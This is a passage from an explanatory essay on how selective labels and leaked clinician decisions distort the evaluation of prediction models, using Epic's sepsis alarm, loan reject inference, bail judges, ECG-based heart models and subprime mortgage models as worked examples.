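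To find out how well a model can do with such hints, they trained neural networks on hospital charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The bill for a patient with a heart attack lists a chest X-ray, two blood tests for heart damage and an aspirin tablet, but not the test results. The networks received each patient's demographic details, what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, and the charges from the first day.

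The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model that guesses scores .5, and one that ranks every patient correctly scores 1. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared their AUROCs with published ones for models that read the full medical record, including test results, vital signs and doctors' notes:

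| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | .89 | .95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | .71 | .77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | .82 | .86 |

The charge-based scores did almost as well as the full-record models, which had 24 hours of data, even though the charges for a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m. covered only half an hour. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that full-record models may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders". They suggest that a model should beat the charge-based scores before anyone claims it can guide doctors.

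That is a sensible benchmark, but the comparison doesn't show where the full-record models get their accuracy. Those models were built on data from other hospitals and patients. Networks given only demographic and admission details, without charges, already achieved most of the accuracy. Charges also reflect more than a doctor's opinion of a patient's condition. A charge for a ventilator, for example, means that the patient could not breathe unaided. So the study shows that a model could reach a high score largely from records of doctors' actions, but not that the published models did.

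A model that does work this way can mislead the doctor using it. Suppose she suspects a blood clot, orders a scan, and rules the clot out when the scan is clear. A model that has learned to associate the order with bad outcomes will still rate the patient as high risk because of a suspicion the doctor no longer has.

### A sepsis alarm tested before treatment

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves survival. Epic, whose medical-record software serves more than half of American patients, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Such an alarm is most useful if it goes off before doctors suspect sepsis.

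Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether it does. They used the model's scores for 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which (4.9 percent) involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, calculated the AUROC, and repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as the first sign that a clinician was acting on a suspicion of sepsis.

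| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | .87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | .62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | .47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, 5 percent of the model's alerts were right, about the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random. This wasn't visible in the middle row, which resembles the way researchers usually test such models. In 85 percent of the septic cases, clinicians placed one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the criteria, so many of the scores in that row came after somebody had already recognised the problem.

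The way Epic built the model makes leakage plausible. Antibiotics were among its inputs, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis in the training data as the time when the clinician intervened. A model trained to predict that time partly copies clinicians' decisions, even if its builders wanted to predict the disease. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

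But an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. Septic patients had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by number of orders to check whether this explained the model's worse performance before treatment. The model still did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap narrowed for patients with more orders.

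They also trained a simple baseline model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the baseline's AUROC fell by .09 (from .60 to .51) and that of Epic's model fell by .15 (from .62 to .47). Because the baseline did not use orders, more than half of the drop for Epic's model may be unrelated to its use of them.

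Taking each patient's highest score also makes the test harder. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days and had far more chances to produce one high score. This could lower the AUROC, even below .5, without any leakage. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that most evaluations are not comprehensive and that many score whole patients this way.

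These objections weaken the explanation more than the practical finding, which is that the model's alerts at this hospital gave doctors almost no useful warning before they had begun to act. But Epic had said, in response to an earlier Michigan study, that the model was meant to find the harder cases that clinicians might otherwise miss, TechTarget reported.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues that hospitals using the same model had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis. The mortality figure comes from a comparison of patients before and after one hospital introduced alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider this comparison highly vulnerable to bias,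 because the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases.

The evidence for the effect on antibiotics is better. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients got antibiotics faster, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, when staff could see the alerts. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alert that only reflects one clinician's suspicion can still speed up treatment if it reaches a colleague who has not heard about it. Such an alert would not help a patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis.

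### The second version of the model

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which each hospital system trains on its own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including the University of Michigan. The AUROC before patients met the criteria for sepsis ranged from .82 to .92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it was still .80 to .90. Among the septic patients the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. They excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count,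 who made up 10 to 30 percent of the septic cases. False alarms remained common, since at a threshold that caught 60 percent of septic patients, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in the Boston area, without showing anyone its scores. Its AUROC was .89 on the definition of sepsis it was trained for. Discarding scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic did not lower it, but discarding scores from after the first lactate test lowered it to .75. That last step also raised another measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared. The drop in AUROC may therefore come partly from comparing sicker patients with each other.

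So the new version has largely passed the test that the original failed. But clinicians' decisions still determine who counts as having had sepsis. Both evaluations used the Sepsis-3 definition, which in hospital data requires organ failure and a suspected infection, and the researchers inferred suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out every septic patient whom nobody treated. If the model had flagged such a patient, the alert would have counted as a false alarm.

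The recorded time of onset can also differ from the time when clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that perfectly predicts when a patient will meet that definition could therefore still recommend treatment too late.

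### Four hundred refused applicants

A refused loan applicant leaves no repayment history, whereas an untreated septic patient stays in the hospital's records. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, its officers approve 600, and 30 of those default. The bank can't tell from its records whether the officers were right to refuse the other 400, even though a 95 percent repayment rate among approved borrowers sounds like good judgement.

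| Of the 400 refused, number who would have defaulted | Correct decisions among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 400 | 97% |

All three rows fit the records equally well. This is the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes we observe. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

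The problem favours a copy of the officers over a model that disagrees with them. A copy that makes the same 1,000 decisions has the same 95 percent repayment rate, and its wrongful refusals don't lower that rate. Suppose another model would have refused 50 of the approved applicants and accepted 50 of the refused ones. The bank can look up the first group and might find that 12 of them defaulted. The second model is better if fewer than 12 of the other 50 would have defaulted, but the bank has no repayment records for them.

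More data from the same officers will not help, because even a million applications handled the same way would give a very precise default rate for approved borrowers but would still leave the rate for refused applicants unknown.

### Reject inference

Credit modellers have long tried to fill the gap by estimating how the refused applicants would have behaved, which they call reject inference. For applicants who look alike on all the recorded cues, let a be the share the officers approved, d_A the default rate among those approved and d_R the rate there would have been among those refused. The default rate for the whole group is then

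d = a·d_A + (1 − a)·d_R

The bank knows everything on the right except d_R. Suppose 100 self-employed applicants have similar incomes, debts and years in business. The officers approved 60, of whom 6 defaulted, and refused 40. The answer depends on what the modeller assumes about those 40:

| Assumption about the 40 refused | Assumed defaults among them | Default rate for the group |
|---|---|---|
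| They would default as often as the approved | 4 | 10% |
| They would default three times as often | 12 | 18% |
| They would all default | 40 | 46% |

The first assumption is right if the officers' choice among these 100 people depended only on things that don't predict default, such as how busy the office was that day. It is wrong if the officers saw a warning sign that nobody recorded, such as an applicant failing to explain a large withdrawal. The bank would then underestimate the risk of lending to the applicants it refused. Common techniques, such as giving extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones, rest on the first assumption, however sophisticated the calculation.

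A modeller who thinks the officers knew more than is in the file can raise the assumed default rate of refused applicants by a multiplier, as in the second row. But if the multiplier comes from the officers' opinion of their refusals, the model will confirm that opinion. If the modeller goes further and treats every refusal as a default, the model learns which applicants the officers used to refuse, and a model supposedly trained on outcomes becomes largely a copy of the officers.

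Some banks can look up whether an applicant they refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid. This gives them real outcomes, but only for people another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms. If that lender shares the bank's prejudices, the bank still has no outcomes for the applicants both wrongly refuse.

Reject inference also needs approved applicants who are similar to the rejected ones. If the officers always refuse people with less than a year in business, there are no such applicants, and the modeller has to extrapolate from older firms. The method is therefore most reliable where the officers treated similar applicants differently for no good reason, but a model that copies their judgement removes that inconsistency.

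### Approving some applicants at random

The bank could avoid these assumptions by lending to some of the people its officers would refuse. Suppose it picks 40 of the 400 by lottery and 8 of them default. Its best estimate is then that 20 percent of the 400, or 80 people, would default if given loans and the other 320 would repay. With only 40 loans, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent.

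If the bank loses money when more than 10 percent of loans default, refusing the whole group was probably sensible, so this would not mean that the officers made 320 mistakes. The lottery lets the bank look for a subgroup that is better than the group's average. A builder can add the 40 borrowers to the training data, counting each ten times to represent the 400, and can test both a model that copies the officers and a rival model on applicants the officers didn't choose. Forty loans are too few to identify such a subgroup reliably, but repeating the lottery for several years might provide enough.

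A bank that approves some applicants at random takes on a known number of bad loans, and it can treat the losses as a research expense. Courts cannot release dangerous defendants at random, and doctors cannot withhold treatment at random, so they have to rely on variation that already exists.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Experts who handle similar cases often differ in how many they approve. Suppose the bank gives each application to whichever officer is free, so every officer gets about the same mix. Out of every 1,000 applications, the strict officers approve 600 and see 30 defaults, and the lenient ones approve 700 and see 56.

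The bank can now compare a model with the strict officers without guessing anyone's outcome. It takes the 700 applicants whom the lenient officers approved and has the model refuse the 100 it rates riskiest, which leaves 600 approvals, as many as the strict officers made. If 35 of those 100 defaulted, the model's approvals include 21 defaults, compared with 30 among the strict officers' approvals. The comparison is fair as long as the two groups of officers received similar applicants.

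*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this method on bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. A defendant can fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the labels are selective in the same way as the bank's.

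A model trained on the defendants whom judges had released was better than the stricter judges at selecting whom else to jail from among those the lenient judges had released. A wider simulation, which also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, suggested that the model could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. Leniency alone does not explain the judges' decisions. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed court.

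Kleinberg and colleagues also built an expert copy, a model trained to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. Decisions based on this copy had better results than the judges' own. The researchers infer that whatever moved judges away from their usual policy, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, was mostly noise. This repeats Goldberg's result in a setting where the decisions had serious consequences. But the copy did worse than the model trained on outcomes, as one would expect if the judges' usual policy contained mistakes.

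An average can hide a few experts whose exceptions are worth keeping. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a related method to measure whether judges improve on an algorithm's bail advice when they overrule it. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. A single model trained to copy all the judges would probably lose most of what the better 10 percent knew.

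Comparing lenient with strict officers is less reliable if the bank wants to know about the extra applicants themselves. The lenient officers approved 100 more people, and 26 more defaulted. We can conclude that applicants near the borderline default 26 percent of the time only if the lenient officers approve everyone the strict ones would, plus another 100. They might instead be better or worse at telling good applicants from bad.

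*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) works through an example with 1,000 people accused of negligence, 600 of whom were negligent. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable, 590 people in all. Another finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful liable, 510 in all. The first judge looks harsher by 80 people, but she finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer careful ones, so the difference is not a group of 80 borderline cases. A researcher who compared the two judges' cases to study how liability affects people could reach a badly misleading conclusion.

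The lenient officers' records also contain nothing about the 300 applicants even they refused. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, address the corresponding gap in bail data by extrapolating from judges with different release rates to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The bank would have to extrapolate a long way. If each further hundred applicants defaulted at the same 26 percent, approving all 1,000 would produce 134 defaults. If the rate instead rose to 35, 45 and 55 percent for successive hundreds, there would be 191.

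All of these comparisons depend on some officers being more generous than others. Once the bank replaces them with a single copy, it loses the more generous officers' approvals, which could have shown that a refusal was wrong. The bank then has a greater need for a lottery.

### Heart patients whom nobody tested

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that a model trained on selected cases can rank the other cases backwards, not just less accurately. They studied models that look for blocked heart arteries in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. To confirm a blockage, doctors have to thread a tube into the arteries, and they do this only for patients they already suspect of having one.

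An ECG shows only some blockages. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs, 100 have a blockage that the ECG doesn't show. Because of symptoms or blood tests, doctors test 80 of those 100 for a blockage but only 45 of the other 900. Of the 125 tested patients, 64 percent have a blockage, compared with about 2 percent of the 875 untested ones.

Next, suppose 1,000 patients have alarming ECGs and 300 of them have a blockage. Based on the ECG alone, doctors test 90 percent of the patients with a blockage and 90 percent of those without. Then 30 percent of the tested patients have a blockage, and so do 30 percent of the untested.

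| | Blockage among the tested | Blockage among the untested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking ECG | 64% | 2% |
| Alarming ECG | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that those with a normal ECG are at higher risk. The doctor must have had a strong reason to test somebody whose ECG looked fine, and in the model the normal ECG stands in for what the doctor knew. The rule is dangerous when applied to patients no doctor had reason to test.

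The real data show a reversal of this kind. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone the procedure, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass. Among these patients, the models' AUROCs were .74 to .77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without any such test and looked for deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer had done to find missed heart attacks. The AUROCs for these visits were .38 to .48, all worse than chance.

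The two figures refer to different outcomes as well as different patients, so selection may not explain the whole reversal. Doctors may decide not to give a very frail patient a stent because it would not help her, and a model that predicts stents might rightly give her a low score even if she is likely to die within a month. But the results from further models, trained on patients in Chongqing, mostly fit the theory. Models trained to recognise kinds of heart attack that tend to show on an ECG still ranked the untested Americans fairly well, with AUROCs of .68 to .71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored .31. Among the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34 percent had a major cardiac event, compared with 6 percent of the tenth it rated most at risk.

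In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the problem by giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients. This method, the medical equivalent of the most common form of reject inference, did not prevent the reversal. Weighting worked only when they used each patient's true probability of being tested, which depended partly on clinical information the model did not have. A bank in the same position would need to know what its officers noticed about applicants but did not record.

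### Expert guesses in place of outcomes

Sometimes no test could have revealed the outcome. After a cardiac arrest many patients remain in a coma, and if doctors expect no recovery they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can find out whether she would have woken up.

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, the outcome was unknown because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or because of another fatal event such as organ failure. Modellers have often counted these deaths as failures to recover, which is like counting every refused applicant as a defaulter. A model trained this way largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw or limit treatment. Shen and colleagues instead had at least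 three clinical experts read each patient's case and estimate the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

They then trained models that gave these guesses more or less influence, and evaluated each model separately on the two groups of patients. For patients with known outcomes, they used the AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. For the other patients, they could measure only the average distance between the models' predictions and the experts' guesses.

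| Influence of the guesses | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from the guesses, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .882 | .116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | .883 | .230 | 12 points |
| Strong | .884 | .407 | 5 points |

The three models have nearly the same AUROC, but for patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's probabilities differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. Families and doctors decide about life support partly based on whether the chance of recovery is near zero, so a hospital that chose a model by its AUROC would have ignored the most important difference between them.

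The last column measures agreement rather than accuracy. The model without guesses was probably too optimistic, because 68 percent of the patients it learned from had recovered, and doctors presumably withdrew treatment from those with worse prospects. The model that followed the guesses closely lost accuracy as a result where the truth was known. Its Brier score of .407 is worse than the .25 it would get by giving every patient a 50 percent chance.

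The guesses can also contain the mistake that hid the outcomes. If doctors are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, they withdraw treatment from such patients too often, and experts with the same training will probably judge afterwards that those patients had little chance. A model that copies these guesses would then predict that the next such patient is unlikely to recover, and if the doctor withdraws treatment, the patient's death will look like a correct prediction. Shen and colleagues treat the guesses as evidence of what experts believe, not as outcomes. Disagreements among the experts are still useful because they identify patients about whom the profession has no settled view. Where the experts agree that recovery is unlikely, only patients whose treatment continued anyway could show whether the experts are right.

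## Cases unlike those the experts were tested on

Suppose the bank has scored its loan officer and the model that copies her on several thousand car loans to salaried people, including some applicants it approved by lottery, and both did well. It now wants to use the model for loans to restaurant owners, in another country, or during a recession. The track record contains no such loans, so the bank has to decide how well a good score on one kind of loan predicts performance on another.

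### Three ways to leave the tested range

New applications can differ from the recorded ones in the mix of cases, the values of the cues, or how the cues relate to repayment.

Suppose that 95 percent of the recorded applicants were salaried and 5 percent self-employed, and that the officer was right about 90 percent of the salaried and 60 percent of the self-employed. Overall, she was right 88.5 percent of the time. At a new branch where 40 percent of applicants are self-employed, she will be right 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78 percent of the time, even though she judges each kind of applicant as well as before. The bank can predict this drop if it has measured her accuracy on enough cases of each kind. The copy's accuracy may fall further, because a formula fitted to all her scores mostly reflects how she treats salaried people. If she judges the self-employed by a different rule, the formula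 can miss it, and a poor fit on 5 percent of the recorded cases hardly affects its overall agreement with her.

New values of the cues are harder to deal with. If the recorded incomes ran from 20,000 to 80,000 and the formula adds a point for every 10,000, it will add 40 points for an income of 400,000, on a scale that ends at 10. The officer would probably treat a very rich applicant as about as safe as a comfortable one, but she has no track record on very rich applicants either. More flexible models don't solve the problem. A model built from decision trees would give this applicant the same points for income as someone near the top of the recorded range, and a neural network could return almost any score. All of these models might fit the recorded scores equally well, so the bank can't use the record to choose between them.

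When the relation between cues and outcome changes, estimates that used to be accurate can become wrong. Suppose 20 percent of applicants with a recent missed payment used to default, and the officers estimated exactly that. Then the town's main employer starts paying wages late, careful people miss payments too, and the default rate in this group falls to 8 percent. If the officers keep estimating 20 percent, their shared error rises from 0 to 12 percentage points. An officer who knows about the late wages can lower her estimate, but the copy will keep returning 20 percent until somebody refits it. Refitting it to the officers' scores helps only if the officers have noticed the change.

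| What is new | Loan officer | Copy | Visible in the applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of familiar cases | As accurate as before on each kind | May fit formerly rare kinds badly | Yes |
| Values of the cues | Guesses from general knowledge | Extends its formula | Yes |
| Relation between cues and repayment | Can adjust if she knows the reason | Applies the old relation | No, only in later repayments |

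A recession is likely to bring all three changes together.

### Conditions for skilled intuition

How far to trust the officer's guess about an unfamiliar applicant depends on how she learned to judge familiar ones. Kahneman and Klein (2009) give two conditions for skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition and Klein had studied skilled fire commanders.

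Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and found a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model copied from nurses on an adult ward would therefore have counted those cues as evidence against infection in newborns, however well it agreed with the nurses it was fitted to.

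Stock-picking fails the condition of regularity because a publicly known cue that predicted a share's future price would already have changed the price. In other environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A model that copied his hunches would have predicted typhoid accurately for as long as he kept infecting the patients he suspected.

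The conditions apply to each task separately. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they are skilled at, although people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know this better. Kahneman and Klein also count recognising an anomalous situation as a sign of true expertise. A formula fitted to experts' verdicts can't do this unless its builder adds the ability, so it will score an unusual case, such as a restaurant owner, as readily as a familiar one, such as a bus driver.

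Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms for approving personal loans, because defaults are rare and hard to predict. But they say any algorithm should be used only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. They also want people to keep supervising it, but warn that operators become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues similarly argue that whether a heuristic is good depends on how well it suits the environment. One heuristic they have studied, take-the-best, compares two options on the most important cue and moves to the next cue only if there is a tie. Suppose the officer compares applicants this way, first on missed payments, then on debt, then on years in the job, and that a good value on these cues is really worth 4, 2 and 1 points. An applicant who is good only on missed payments deserves 4 points, and one who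 is good only on the other two cues deserves 3, so the heuristic picks the right person. It always will with these weights, because each is larger than the sum of those after it.

In a town where the cues are worth 3, 2 and 2 points, the same two applicants deserve 3 and 4, and the heuristic picks the wrong one. A copy that reproduced the officer's choices perfectly in both towns would be wrong wherever she is. Gigerenzer's group also argues that simple rules often predict new cases better than elaborate ones, because they depend on fewer estimates that could be wrong. Dawes's success with equal weights supports this. A copy of a crude rule may therefore remain more accurate in a new setting than a copy of a finely tuned one, provided that each cue still predicts in the same direction, which was not true of some cues in the newborns.

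### Meehl's broken leg

In the original version of Meehl's broken-leg example, from the 1950s, a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are so rare that someone building the formula would be unlikely to record them as a cue, and a sample would contain too few to estimate a weight. But a person can work out without a sample that the professor probably won't go.

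This is a serious argument for keeping the expert involved on unfamiliar cases, where decisive facts that nobody recorded are probably more common. The usual reply is that experts see broken-leg exceptions too often. Kahneman and Klein note that in about 20 studies Meehl reviewed in 1954, statistical predictions were more accurate than human ones in almost every case, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. They also cite a later review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical judgements were better in 63, clinicians were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. If clinicians had mainly used their extra information to spot real exceptions, they should have been more accurate more often. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm also did worse than it.

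An expert has to be very selective about overriding a formula. Suppose a formula is right on 70 percent of ordinary applications and wrong whenever there is a broken leg. Among 1,000 applications, the officer correctly spots 10 broken legs and wrongly sees one in another 90. If she reverses the formula's decision on all 100, she gains 10 right answers from the real broken legs. On the other 90, she turns 63 right answers into wrong ones and 27 wrong answers into right ones. Overall, she gets 26 fewer right answers than the formula would have alone.

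More generally, let p be the formula's accuracy on ordinary cases and q the share of her reversals that involve a real broken leg. Each real one gains a right answer, and each imagined one loses 2p − 1 on average. She improves on the formula if q > (1 − q)(2p − 1), which simplifies to

q > (2p − 1) / 2p

If p is 90 percent, at least 44 percent of her reversals must be justified, and if p is 70 percent, at least 29 percent must be. If the formula is right on only 55 percent of cases of some unfamiliar kind, 9 percent is enough. The reply to Meehl's example is therefore strongest inside the tested range, where the evidence for it comes from. But the bank doesn't know p for cases it has never scored. It doesn't know q either, although experts' departures from their own formulas (the C term of the lens model) did contain some valid information in earlier studies.

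### Forecasting temperatures in unfamiliar cities

In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether modelling people's judgements helps with prediction in places where those people have no outcome data. They distinguish out-of-sample prediction, such as forecasting sales at another shop in an established market, from out-of-population prediction, such as forecasting sales at a chain's first shop in a new country.

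The researchers asked 1,440 online workers in the United States to forecast the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one American city, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Half of the participants worked unaided. The others chose one of 18 large American metropolitan areas and saw a model of its temperatures before making their forecasts. Nobody received feedback. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for each city, 4,320 curves in all, and compared the curves' errors with those of the raw estimates.

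The curves reduced the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit for people who had worked unaided and by 0.63 degrees for those who had seen a model. These gains are small, about 5 percent of the average errors of 16.1 and 12.7 degrees. They were largest for the southern cities.

| Target city | Error, unaided | Error after seeing a US city's model | Further reduction from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
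| United States | 14.5° | 9.7° | about 0° |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9° | 12.5° | about 0.7° |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9° | 15.9° | about 1.3° |

(The last column is the total reduction that Hardy and colleagues report minus the reduction from seeing the model.)

Seeing an American city's temperatures helped most for other American cities, and fitting a curve helped most for southern ones. One plausible reason is that people give more erratic estimates for places they know little about, so a curve has more noise to remove. That would be the same gain in consistency that Goldberg found, and finding it where people know least would be encouraging.

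But the experiment did not test a copied rule on unfamiliar cases, because each curve for Sydney was fitted to fresh estimates for Sydney. The participants had already extrapolated to the new hemisphere, and the curve only smoothed their estimates. Averaging each person's estimates for the months before and after worked about as well as the curve. A participant who believed that Sydney is hot in July would get a smooth curve with its peak in July. Such a test would have required the researchers to fit a model to people's estimates for northern cities, with cues such as latitude and distance from the sea, and then run it on southern ones. A rule that made July warm everywhere would presumably have failed badly.

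The participants were also lay people whose knowledge of the weather varied. Hardy and colleagues separately analyzed the top tenth on a weather quiz. For southern cities, these people's adjustments to the American temperatures greatly reduced the error, presumably because they knew about the reversed seasons, a kind of broken leg. The average participant's adjustments made little difference there. For American cities, where the model needed almost no correction, even the best-informed participants' adjustments made it slightly worse.

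A bank should therefore collect new judgements for the new kind of loan. If its officers know something about restaurants, it can have them score a few hundred restaurant applications and fit a model to those scores.

### Shadow ratings

European banks use models that copy experts, even for portfolios on which the experts have been little tested, and their supervisors know this. The ECB's 2026 guide asks a bank that uses a shadow rating model, which copies a rating agency's grades, to justify choosing it over a model that predicts defaults, document the alternatives it considered, and justify continuing to use it. The bank should set explicit thresholds for how well the model must explain the agency's ratings, and act when the model misses them. It should adjust the ratings if they reflect anything other than the risk of default. It also has to show that the data behind the model are representative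 of its actual borrowers.

The guide says banks should take all reasonable steps to show how well the model predicts defaults among the borrowers they use it for. Banks with too few defaults to do this should at least show how well the model predicts the agency's ratings. This second check measures agreement with the agency rather than accuracy in predicting defaults, and it works only for borrowers that have a rating. For firms too small to buy a rating, the bank has neither defaults nor ratings to check the model against, so its case for using the model depends on the claim that small firms resemble the large ones the agency rated.

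That claim is open to doubt because small firms have turnover and assets of a size the agency rarely saw. The same ratio of debt to assets can also mean something different for them, since a large company in trouble may be able to issue bonds and a family firm cannot. The ECB has a test for a related problem. When a bank uses outside data to estimate default rates, it must compare them with its own. If there is a material difference that the distribution of borrowers across grades and segments cannot explain, the ECB treats it as a sign that the outside data are unrepresentative.

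With few borrowers, such a comparison has little statistical power. A bank that lends to 200 small firms and predicts a 1 percent annual default rate expects two defaults a year. If the true rate were 2 percent and defaults were independent, it would still see two or fewer in nearly one year out of four. The comparison becomes informative only after many years, and the relation between the cues and default may have changed by then.

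### When lenders' incentives changed

In the collapse of American subprime mortgages, such a change happened without any sign in the cues. The model that failed was trained on outcomes rather than expert judgments, so it is only a comparison here. In *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig attribute the model's failure to a change in how lenders behaved.

A lender that keeps a mortgage on its books has reason to find out things that are not on the form, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. From 2000, subprime lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors, who saw only recorded facts such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Lenders then had less reason to find out anything else. The borrowers they approved were riskier than earlier borrowers with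 the same credit score.

In the 2009 working version of their paper, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, and the model's predictions were 7.8 percentage points too low on average. Its errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of their houses, for whom the unrecorded information had mattered most. They also checked whether such models lose accuracy after a year or two regardless, by using models fitted to the preceding years to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero.

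Refitting removed only part of the error. For loans made in 2006, the old model's predictions were 25.5 points too low, and those of a model fitted to all the data up to 2005 were still 15.1 points too low. Falling house prices account for some of the error. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year and also included the later change in house prices, about half of the error remained.

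They found that the credit score and relative size of the loan explained only about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997, but almost 50 percent by 2006. The 2015 version by Rajan and colleagues adds that the interest rate, which is a lender's judgement of risk, became a worse predictor of default over the same period. A model that copied lenders' rates from those two cues would have agreed with the lenders more and more closely while their judgements were becoming less predictive of default, and a bank that monitored only agreement would have mistaken this for improvement.

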